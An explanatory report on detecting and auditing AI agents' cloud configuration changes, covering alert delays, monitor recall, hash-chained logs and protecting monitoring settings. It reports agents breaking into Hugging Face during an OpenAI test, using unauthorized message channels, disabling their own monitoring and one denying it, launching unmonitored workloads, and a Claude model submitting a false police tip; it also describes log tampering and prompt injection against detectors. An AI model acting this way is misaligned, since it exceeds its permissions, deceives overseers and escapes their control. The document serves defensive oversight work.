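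People's habits also change. An engineer who pastes a chatbot's command into a terminal will produce a command in the chatbot's style. Researchers also have trouble finding examples of purely human work. In at least 5% of the pull requests labeled as human in AgenTag's data, the contributor disclosed that an agent had helped.

Behavior is most useful for deciding which changes to investigate first. It shouldn't raise a grade above "unknown" by itself, because the studies don't provide an error rate for a single configuration change under a shared role.

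### Testing with known changes

A team can test its matching by making changes whose authors it already knows. Each change should be harmless, such as opening a port in a test network with nothing on it. The people who run the matching shouldn't see the list of authors until they have finished.

| Route | Change by an agent | Change by a person | Change by an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Agent calls the tool | Engineer sends the same call from a test program | Script signs in and sends the call |
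| Shell command | Agent runs the command | Engineer types the command | Scheduled script runs the command |
| Pull request | Agent edits the firewall file | Engineer edits the file | Update bot edits the file |
| Triggered function | Agent calls the function | Engineer calls the function | Timer starts the function |

AWS's lab exercise for its MCP server is a small version of this test. It includes no unmarked agents and doesn't test whether changes by people or scripts are also marked, so it can't measure missed agent changes or false attributions to agents.

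The results should include coverage, precision and recall for each route. Suppose agents, people and programs each make 100 changes by shell command. If 84 of the agents' changes left some record of an agent's involvement, coverage is 84%. If the system attributes 80 changes to agents and 76 of those attributions are correct, its precision is 95% and its recall is 76%. The team should also report how many results were "unknown", since a system can avoid nearly all errors by labelling most changes that way.

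An overall recall of 85% across the four routes could hide a serious weakness, such as 100% on three of them but 40% on shell commands, which may be the route that most of the company's agents use. As with the commit detectors, precision falls when agents make fewer of the changes. A system that finds 95% of agents' changes and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else's would have a precision of about 90% if agents made a third of the changes, as in this test, but only 50% if they made 5%.

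The miss rate can be fairly high even if a small test finds no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in 100 independent tests is (1 − p)^100. This equals 5% when p is about 3%, so a team that sees no misses can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3%. If the 100 tests were split evenly across four routes, with 25 tests each, the limit for each route would be about 11%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 tests without a miss.

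Those figures assume independent tests, and 100 runs of one script aren't independent. The team should vary the agent, the laptop, the time of day and the wording of the task, and run the tests while engineers are making their usual changes. A quiet test network has a λ close to zero, so tests there would miss most chance matches.

The team should also test how the system handles missing evidence. Zhao suggests starting with complete records of known cases, deleting fields or whole records, and counting how often the system correctly returns "unknown". Zhao hasn't run this test, but Wong and Chen's experiment with the missing process suggests that it would expose errors that don't appear when records are complete. For the open port, the team could delete the agent's trace and see whether the system returns "unknown" or attributes the change to the engineer.

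An update to the agent, its tracing software or the platform's log format can stop records from matching. Running a small set of known changes automatically after each update would reveal the problem before an investigator needed the records.

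## Raising an alarm while the change can still be stopped or undone

An investigator can match records a month after a change if the records survive, but an alarm has to come much sooner. Someone who learns of the open port within minutes can delete the firewall rule before a stranger finds the database. Deleting the rule a day later still closes the port, but anyone who copied data in the meantime still has it.

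### Where the time goes

Detection delay is the time between a change taking effect and the first alert. When the alert comes from a log, this delay includes the time it takes for the platform to deliver the record, a monitoring system to take it in, and a detector to evaluate it. Someone then has to respond to the alert, which takes more time.

On AWS, log delivery is often the longest of the automated steps. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes between a request and the delivery of its log, but AWS doesn't guarantee that time. Customers can't shorten this delay. According to an expert's answer in the AWS forum thread *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures*, the interval is the same for everyone because sending events in batches keeps the service reliable during attacks and partial failures.

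Tracebit, a security company, processes CloudTrail events within seconds of delivery. It also lists EventBridge and CloudWatch Logs, two other AWS services, as ways to receive them. A team could make a harmless change and measure how long the event takes to arrive by each route.

Evaluation takes almost no time if a rule tests each record on arrival. A search that runs every five minutes adds two and a half minutes on average, and a periodic comparison with the approved configuration can add hours. In 2024 a customer of Panther, which sells security monitoring, reported about 15 minutes between an event and its alert. Panther attributed this mainly to CloudTrail, but it put CloudTrail's delivery time at about five minutes and didn't break down the rest.

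Companies rarely publish how long people take to respond to alerts. OpenAI did in its technical report on a July 2026 incident, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

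OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

These delays matter more for agents than for people because agents can work faster. An agent that makes one change every two seconds makes 150 changes in the five minutes before the first alert.

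| Time elapsed | Changes at one every two seconds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes (CloudTrail's average delivery time) | 150 |
| 15 minutes (the Panther customer's delay) | 450 |
| 60 minutes (OpenAI's two targets combined) | 1,800 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes (OpenAI's response on July 19) | 10,020 |

The pace is an assumption, and OpenAI hasn't reported how many changes its agents made per minute. At one change a minute, a five-minute delay would allow only five changes. Limiting how fast an agent can make changes therefore reduces the damage even if the alarm comes no sooner.

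### A fixed rule for the open port

A fixed rule compares the fields of a record with values that someone chose in advance. For the firewall example, it could look like this in simplified form:

```
event:     AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress, with no error code
port:      protocol is "-1", or fromPort <= 5432 <= toPort
source:    cidrIp is 0.0.0.0/0, or cidrIpv6 is ::/0
action:    send an alert
urgent if: invokedBy names an AWS MCP server, or
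           the role's name starts with "agent-role"
```

The second line tests whether the new range includes port 5432, because a rule that matched only 5432 would miss an agent that opened every port. The value "-1" means all protocols, and so all ports. The third line covers both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses.

The rule sends an alert whether or not the change is marked as an agent's, because the open port exposes the database equally whoever opened it, and an agent's shell command may leave no mark. A mark only makes the alert more urgent, because the agent may already be making its next change.

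This rule still misses the ranges 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1, which together cover every IPv4 address, because neither matches the third line. A better version would alert on any range much larger than the company's own networks. The team also needs rules for other operations with the same effect, such as attaching a more permissive security group to the server.

A broader rule could alert on any change marked as an agent's to permissions, network rules, backups or alert settings. A new permission can let the agent make further changes, a network rule can expose a system, and deleting a backup can remove the means of undoing other changes. Without the mark, the rule would also report every routine change that people make to these settings.

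How well rules work depends on what the records contain. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which Kekatos and colleagues ran general safety rules over saved agent sessions. The rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless sessions, because the records lacked approvals and timestamps. A rule against unapproved firewall changes can't distinguish approved changes from unapproved ones if nobody recorded the approvals.

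Shah and Kathrotia used 240 constructed sessions, half of them with a deliberate fault, to test the effect of richer records. Many of the faults occurred inside the agent's software. For example, the software lost one of the user's restrictions or reused an old approval.

| Record | Faulty sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spans in the OpenTelemetry style | 23.3% | 35.0% |
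| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% |

They designed both the faults and the records, so the high scores are probably optimistic. The 120 harmless sessions produced no false alarms, but by the same calculation as for the matching tests, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.5%.

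### Unusual activity

A statistical detector flags departures from a learned baseline, so nobody has to anticipate each dangerous change. It needs a history of ordinary activity and enough new activity to compare with that history.

AWS CloudTrail Insights looks for unusual patterns in an account's management requests. According to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*, it typically delivers findings within 30 minutes of the activity. The first finding can take up to 36 hours after a customer turns the feature on.

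A single command to open port 5432 would barely change an account's activity, so Insights would probably not report it. It would be much more likely to report a run of 150 firewall changes in five minutes, but by the time the finding arrived, an agent working at that pace could have made 900 changes. Anomaly detection is therefore more useful as a backup for the rules than as the main alarm. Baselines built on an engineer's habits also remain a problem when the agent uses that engineer's account.

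### A language model that reads the session

Neither kind of detector can judge whether a change fits the engineer's request, but a language model given the session can attempt to. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to find out why a reporting tool can't connect, and the agent might run a command that allows connections from the whole internet. The model could compare the request with the command and flag that allowing one address would have been enough.

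The alarm system needs a record of the instruction and the full command, but OpenTelemetry leaves out both by default. It should also read the original session instead of the agent's own summary. Agent software often summarizes older parts of a long conversation to save space, and *Lost in Context Compaction*, cited by Shah and Kathrotia, found that these summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's restrictions. A summary could therefore omit an engineer's early instruction not to expose the database.

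The text can also mislead the detector, because a web page or file that the agent read may contain instructions aimed at any model that reads the session later. Shah and Kathrotia describe a middle option in which a model only extracts facts, such as the port and the purpose of the task, and a fixed rule makes the decision. This limits what the hidden instructions can achieve, although they could still make the model extract the wrong facts.

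Having a model read every session takes a lot of computing, so a simpler filter can run first. Anthropic did this when it searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet. A first scan looked for signs such as public network addresses and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Claude never saw the transcripts that the first scan missed, so the recall of the whole system can't be higher than the filter's.

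### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's systems undergo 10,000 changes a day, of which 5 are harmful. A detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless changes. The expected numbers of alerts are:

```
true alerts:      5 × 0.90      =   4.5 a day
false alerts: 9,995 × 0.01      = about 100 a day
share true:     4.5 / 104.5     = about 4%
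```

Only about one alert in 23 points to a harmful change, even though the detector is right about 99% of the time. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes nearly nine hours a day. Staff who find 22 harmless changes in a row may well stop looking closely before they reach the harmful one.

Raising the recall to 100% would add only one true alert every two days. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps far more. A rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 false alerts a day, and about 31% of all alerts would be true. For half of all alerts to be true, the rate would have to fall to about 0.045%, or about one false alarm per 2,200 harmless changes.

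The company can also run the detector on fewer changes. Suppose 200 of the daily changes affect permissions, network rules or backups, and these include 4 of the 5 harmful ones. If the company ran the detector only on these 200, with the same error rates, it would get about 2 false alerts and 3.6 true ones a day. The team could check them all in a morning, but the detector would not check the fifth harmful change, so overall recall would fall from 90% to 72%.

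Grouping alerts by session ID reduces the work further. If an agent makes 150 similar changes in one run, the team should have one incident to investigate instead of 150.

### How much model-based detectors catch

Shah and Kathrotia report that existing models achieved a recall of at most 49% on sessions in which agents wrote code or ran terminal commands. The figure comes from Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* tested whether a model could list the safety steps that an agent should have taken but didn't, such as deleting a decrypted file after using it. In the firewall example, the missing step might be closing the port after a test. The 49% is therefore a narrower measure than the share of dangerous sessions that the models noticed.

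Feng and colleagues gave each model 240 real agent sessions. Half of these ended with at least one safety step not done, 339 missing steps in total, and the other half had none. The best existing model identified 49% of the missing steps (its recall). For an alarm, it matters more how many faulty sessions a model flagged at all and how many clean ones it flagged by mistake.

| Model | Missing steps identified | Faulty sessions flagged | Clean sessions flagged |
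|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 93.3% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 90.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2% | 63.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 5.6% | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5% | 85.8% | 10.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 reported a problem in 93% of the faulty sessions, though it sometimes named the wrong step, so it is a much better alarm than the 49% figure suggests. Its weakness is false alarms. If 5 of 10,000 daily sessions were faulty, it would flag nearly all 5 and about 2,080 clean ones. DeepSeek's model would flag about 420 clean sessions but miss one or two of the faulty ones.

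The two "Guard" models listed above ObligationGuard are safety models that companies sell or publish for screening AI output, and they did worst. Feng and colleagues suggest that these models' training concentrates on forbidden actions. ObligationGuard is a small model that the researchers trained on 40,000 artificial examples of missing steps. It found more of the missing steps than any other model and raised fewer false alarms than Claude Opus 4.8, but its false-alarm rate of 10.8% is still far too high for a large company to use it on every session.

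Long sessions made the task harder. Across five of the models, average recall fell from 43% when at most four actions followed the earliest lapse to 25% when more than sixteen did. If an agent opens a port at the start of a long repair and forgets to close it, a model that reads the session only at the end is more likely to miss the open port. Checking after every few actions should help, though it requires more model calls.

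The results may overstate how well the detectors perform, because GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidate sessions and wrote the first list of missing steps, which two engineers then corrected. Steps that this model tends to overlook could be missing from the test. On the other hand, the results may understate what newer models can do, since the test left out models such as Claude Opus 5. The test also provides little evidence of how well a model would spot a forbidden change, which may be easier than spotting a missing step because the change is visible.

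Evidence from real incidents is more encouraging but much more limited. Anthropic tested its monitors on three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three. Other new monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the fact, missed one case because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Three known cases can't establish a recall rate, but the miss is a good reason for detectors to check the agent's commands as well as its explanation.

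### Checking before the command runs

If an alert comes after a change has exposed a database, the database stays exposed until someone responds. A check before execution can prevent the exposure, provided the command has to pass through it. The control plane can reject the request through a permission policy, a gateway can stop a tool call, or the agent's software can test the command before running it.

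Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check of this kind for the company's internal tests. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI ran the reviewer on sessions from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI already knew these sessions were harmful, so the test did not measure how often the reviewer would interrupt ordinary work.

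Simple checks add little delay. AEGIS, a program cited by Shah and Kathrotia that scans tool calls before they run, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, or about 1.2 seconds in total for 150 changes. Human approval takes much longer. If someone took one minute to approve each change, the same 150 would take two and a half hours.

Many agents have no such check by default. In an audit by Zuvic, which Shah and Kathrotia also cite, three frameworks for building agents all controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values the agent passed to them. The mistake in the firewall example is in such a value. An agent with permission to edit the firewall could supply 0.0.0.0/0 as easily as the reporting tool's address.

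Writing "never open the database to the internet" in the agent's instruction file doesn't create a check, because the model may ignore or misread it. In Yan's study of these files, cited by Shah and Kathrotia, 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software.

A false alarm after a change has run wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but one that blocks a change beforehand can stop a repair in the middle of an outage. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, checking all 10,000 daily changes before they run would block about 100 legitimate ones a day.

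As with automatic correction, it makes sense to block only changes that are both dangerous and rarely legitimate. Deleting a backup is sometimes necessary but hard to undo, so the software can ask a person first. It should record how many times the agent has used each approval, because an agent that restarts after a crash may otherwise use one approval for several deletions. A changed timeout is easy to restore if the company has kept the old value, so an alert afterward is enough.

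A check before execution doesn't replace the later alert, because a script can hide a command from the agent's software but not from the control plane.

### A false police tip and the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police then found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

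A false tip that Claude submitted through a web form shows how long an agent's action can go unnoticed when no alarm covers it, although the tip wasn't a configuration change. Claude was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. An alarm based only on those instructions might therefore not have gone off. An alarm on every form submission would have caught the tip, probably along with many harmless submissions.

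The police could not easily have noticed, because the tip claimed to come from someone who might have information about the case. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

Anthropic took even longer to find one of the cybersecurity incidents, which happened in January 2026 but wasn't discovered until August. An earlier review of about 141,000 transcripts missed it because the automated search that collected them had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. The incident's transcript wasn't in the collection, so even a detector with perfect recall would have missed it.

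OpenAI's delay was of a different kind, since its staff had several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized channel to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
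- On July 5, after the agents' activity had made an internal service unavailable, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on July 7.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, the day after the July 19 alert.

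OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the failure happened partly because the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' message channel or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May. Each team had a piece of the evidence, and each piece looked manageable alone. An alert about an agent's change should therefore include earlier alerts about the same agent, role or test, even if they went to someone else.

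OpenAI states that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It improved those monitors with knowledge of what had happened, so this is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, similarly concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case it covers if companies had applied it, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. But a list of known incidents can't include any that an agent successfully hid.

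An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On June 27, responders had already traced the activity to the agents but let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, they would have had to pause it unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

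## Protecting the logs and the monitoring settings from the agent

Monitoring depends on configuration settings that determine which events a platform records, where it keeps the records and which changes trigger an alert. An agent with broad permissions can change these settings with the same kind of request it would use to open a database port. It might do so without intending to hide anything. An agent told to cut storage costs might shorten the time that logs are kept, and one told to stop a noisy alert might switch it off.

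OpenAI disclosed two cases of this kind on October 20, 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two of its agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine coding work, and that one of them then wrongly denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

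### Storage the agent can't administer

A customer who needs records for longer than CloudTrail's 90-day history creates a "trail", which delivers log files to S3 storage. AWS recommends sending them to a separate account that only a few trusted administrators can reach. An agent using the Developer role in the production account then can't delete the record of the port it opened. The separation fails if the engineer's laptop also holds credentials for the log account.

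Append-only storage adds a second barrier because it allows new records but blocks edits and deletions. S3 can lock files for a fixed period, or require a second authentication factor to permanently delete one. AWS doesn't allow companies to combine the authentication requirement with automatic deletion of old files, so a company that uses it has to clear out old logs another way.

Neither measure protects a record that never reaches the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records are lost when several programs write to one log at the same time. With two programs, the log silently lost 9.66% of the records, and with eight it lost 31.32%.

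### A hash chain with three records

A hash chain makes later edits visible. The program that writes the log computes a hash of each record together with the hash of the record before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and logging agents' actions, writes this as hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ), where rᵢ is the new record, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". For the open port, three records might look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters:

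```
no.  record                              previous  hash
1    14:26:59  list firewall rules       0000      a41c
2    14:27:45  open 5432 to 0.0.0.0/0    a41c      7be2
3    14:28:30  test the connection       7be2      c093
```

Suppose someone edits record 2 so that it appears to allow only one address. Its hash is now 19d5, which doesn't match the stored 7be2. If the editor also replaces the stored hash, the chain breaks at record 3, which still refers to 7be2. If the editor then recomputes record 3, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in, say, e6f8 instead of the original c093. Only someone who had saved c093 elsewhere could then detect the edit.

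*aiAuthZ* (2026), another design for controlling agents, therefore provides the latest hash so that operators can store it outside the system. It also numbers the records, and its check reports a missing number separately from an altered record.

Another defense is to require a secret key to compute the chain's hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain, and the check caught all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge records. This result was predictable because the same calculation always gives the same answer. None of the five tampering methods tested removed records from the end of the chain. Deleting the last record, such as record 3 above, leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, and nobody can detect the deletion unless someone has saved the last hash or the number of records. An agent that can read the key can write a new chain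 that passes every check.

### Merkle trees and CloudTrail's digest files

To check a hash chain, an auditor has to go through it record by record. A Merkle tree shortens the work by combining hashes in pairs until one, the root, remains:

```
h12  = H(h1 ‖ h2)
root = H(h12 ‖ h3)
```

An auditor who has saved the root can check record 2 with only h1 and h3. The auditor hashes record 2, joins the result to h1, hashes again, and repeats the step with h3. If anyone has altered the record, the final hash won't match the saved root. The two hashes h1 and h3 are the proof, and doubling the log adds only one more. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without rewriting it. Certificate Transparency, the public system that logs websites' security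 certificates, depends on both kinds of proof.

CloudTrail uses a simpler chain of files. Every hour it delivers a digest file containing the names and hashes of the last hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. The `validate-logs` command starts with the newest digest and works backward. It reports altered and missing files, and when a digest is invalid, it reports the period it can't check. In one of AWS's sample runs, 22 of 23 digests are valid, so the logs for one period remain unverified.

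The command checks only log files that a digest lists, and only in their original location. A company that copies its logs elsewhere has to write its own check for the copies. Validation is also a setting, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. It is on by default for trails created in the web console, but customers who use the command line have to turn it on. Anyone with permission to update the trail, possibly including an agent, can turn it off.

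### What a valid chain leaves out

A hash chain proves that nobody has altered the stored records, but not that the log contains every action or describes any action truthfully. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then making aider's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

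A ledger kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28 falsehoods. A separate process kept this ledger, recording the traffic between the agent and its model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. The researchers compared the ledger with the agent's own log to find both missing and invented entries. In a stricter test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean ones.

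Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for protecting it. Given only the agent's log, the model that best separated altered records from clean ones detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Records can also go missing without tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. These rejections left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

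For a run's last command, the ledger holds only the exit code (a number that shows success or failure), because the output never goes back to the model. Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. For one set of runs, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's stored copies, and all 708 calls matched. The runs lasted at most seven minutes each, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that works all day.

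CloudTrail already provides an independent record of the open port, because the agent's software doesn't write the log. An agent's edit to a settings file on a server leaves no independent record unless the company monitors the server.

Zhao proves a general version of this limit. An agent's signed log can be identical, with valid signatures, whether or not the agent also made an unapproved change that it didn't log. Checking that log alone therefore can't establish that every change was approved. One independently recorded change that is missing from a complete list of approvals is enough to disprove that claim.

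*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a hash-chained log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify both completeness and integrity, but its chain can show completeness only for decisions that reached the log.

### Noticing when the records stop

Sequence numbers reveal some missing records. If a log contains records 1, 2 and 4, record 3 is missing. The numbers don't help when records are missing from the end, or when an action never reached the program that assigns the numbers. CloudTrail doesn't number its events sequentially, but its digests can prove that no log files arrived in a given period. This could mean either that nothing happened or that logging had failed.

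Regular test events can distinguish between them. A scheduled program could add and remove a label on an unused security group every ten minutes, while a monitor in another account raises an alert if the record doesn't arrive within 15 minutes of a test. If logging stops just after a successful test, the next test runs ten minutes later and the alert follows 15 minutes after that, 25 minutes after the failure. A shorter interruption may escape notice. If someone stops logging for six minutes, there is a 40% chance that no test runs during that time.

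Test events can also reveal partial losses. If a log loses 9.66% of its records at random, as in the test with two writers, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 20 test events will be missing (1 − 0.9034²⁰). At a loss of 1%, the chance is only 18%, so the team should count missing test events over days rather than hours.

Some trails never work. AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization* explains that CloudTrail creates a company-wide trail in each member account even when a check fails, for example because the storage has the wrong access policy. If the trail's home Region (a geographic group of data centers) is one that accounts must opt into, accounts that haven't done so send no events to the trail. In both cases a list of trails would look complete, but a test event in every account and Region would reveal the gap.

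The arrival of a test event shows only that logging works for that event, so test events may keep arriving on time even if someone filters out the records of another role or operation. The team can reduce this risk by varying the role and operation used in the tests and by keeping the test schedule where the agent can't read it.

### Separate approval for logging and alert settings

The agent's role should have no permission to change logging. AWS warns that anyone with its AWSCloudTrail_FullAccess policy can disable or reconfigure the most important auditing functions in an account. The denied operations should include StopLogging, DeleteTrail, UpdateTrail and PutEventSelectors, which sets the types of event that a trail records. When a legitimate task requires one of them, a second person should approve the exact command.

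An alert on operations that switch off a CloudTrail trail, such as StopLogging, shouldn't depend on that trail. CloudTrail's 90-day event history works without a trail, so a program can search it for a StopLogging request after the trail stops logging. AWS Config has ready-made rules that check whether a trail covers all Regions and whether it sends events to CloudWatch Logs, where many alerts originate.

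An agent can also stop a trail's log files from arriving without changing the trail's settings, for example by tightening the access policy on the storage or removing CloudTrail's permission to use an encryption key. The approval rule should also cover those settings, with test events as a fallback for any that the team overlooks.

Alert rules, including their thresholds, exceptions and recipient lists, need the same protection. Keeping them in a separate repository with named owners prevents an agent from slipping a changed threshold into a long edit about something else. An approval still shows only that an account approved the change, and an agent may have been using that account, as at Manji's startup.

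According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI updated the auto-review tool it requires for internal use of Codex so that it detects and blocks attempts to disable monitoring. The tool relies on a model, which can make mistakes, so it works better alongside withheld permissions than in place of them.

### Newly launched workloads

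Even if a company protects every existing monitor, an agent can launch new software that isn't monitored. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. The agents themselves were still monitored. OpenAI plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of workload (a program or job that runs on the company's machines), and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short.

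Other companies can compare the list of workloads that the control plane reports as running with the list of those that have recently sent a test record. If 400 are running and 393 have reported, someone has to investigate the other seven. A job that starts and finishes between two comparisons appears on neither list. Companies can close that gap by refusing to start unmonitored workloads, which Kubernetes can do at its API server.

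A workload can also drop out of monitoring because of how it is built. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for certain models covers requests made through the Responses interface but not through Chat Completions. An agent that rewrites a program to use Chat Completions removes it from this monitoring without changing anything labeled as a monitoring setting. A check at launch would miss a later rewrite, so the team has to repeat the comparison after updates. Even then, a workload on both lists may be sending incomplete records.

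### What an audit needs besides intact logs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats intact records as one of five conditions for an audit, each with two measures. An auditor has to determine what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed a stated policy, who was responsible and how far to trust the evidence.

| Dimension | Measures | What it requires for the open port |
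|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of necessary fields in each | The command, with its port and address range |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the record; amount of work missing from it | Any refusal, retry or approval before the command |
| Policy checkability | Share of policies that the record can settle; delay before a violation can be determined | The rule on public ports and the fields needed to apply it |
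| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered | The engineer, the agent and any sub-agent or tool between them |
| Evidence integrity | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it | Proof that nobody edited the record afterwards |

The paired measures catch different failures. A log that lists every tool call without its arguments scores 100% for actions recorded but very low for fields recorded. A single missing field, such as approvals, can also make a policy impossible to check, no matter how many events the log contains.

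The integrity scale runs from no protection (0) through append-only storage (1) and hash chains (2) to digital signatures (3). It measures how well a log resists later edits, not whether its entries are true, so the false records in Dai and colleagues' test, which had a hash chain, would qualify for level 2. Nian and colleagues also point out that signing an old log can't show whether anyone changed it before the signing. They call a run auditable if it meets thresholds on seven of the ten measures, but give no guidance on where to set them.

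They compared 11 earlier works with the five conditions. None met all five, and only two offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

| Kind of work | What it offers an auditor | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests: ToolEmu, R-Judge, Agent-SafetyBench | Structured records of test runs | No protection against edits |
| Runtime controls: AgentSpec, AGrail | Checks on actions before they run | No lasting audit record |
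| Monitoring tools: the AgentOps survey | Detailed spans | No chain of responsibility or protection against edits |
| Audit procedures: SMACTR, three-layered auditing | Methods for auditing development, models and applications | No record of an agent's individual actions |
| Accountability proposals: South and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, Ojewale and colleagues | Signed delegation, ideas for making agents visible, hash-chained logs | The tokens cover only authorization, Chan and colleagues built no full system, and the logs follow a model's development and deployment instead of tool calls |

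The ratings depend on what each paper specifies, not on tests of running software. Nian and colleagues give their own framework full marks, but it is a set of definitions rather than a working system, so the comparison makes it look better than it is.

Their evidence comes from three studies. In the first, a program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, of which it rated 269 (44%) critical. About 64% involved tools that accept a model's input without checking it. Security problems are only indirect evidence about auditing, and the count may be too high because only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

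The second study tested AEGIS, the tool-call scanner, which also writes a signed, hash-chained record of each call. It worked with 14 agent frameworks. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. AEGIS blocked all 48 prepared attacks, but with so few attacks, the true miss rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 6%. It wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It recorded the program that made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

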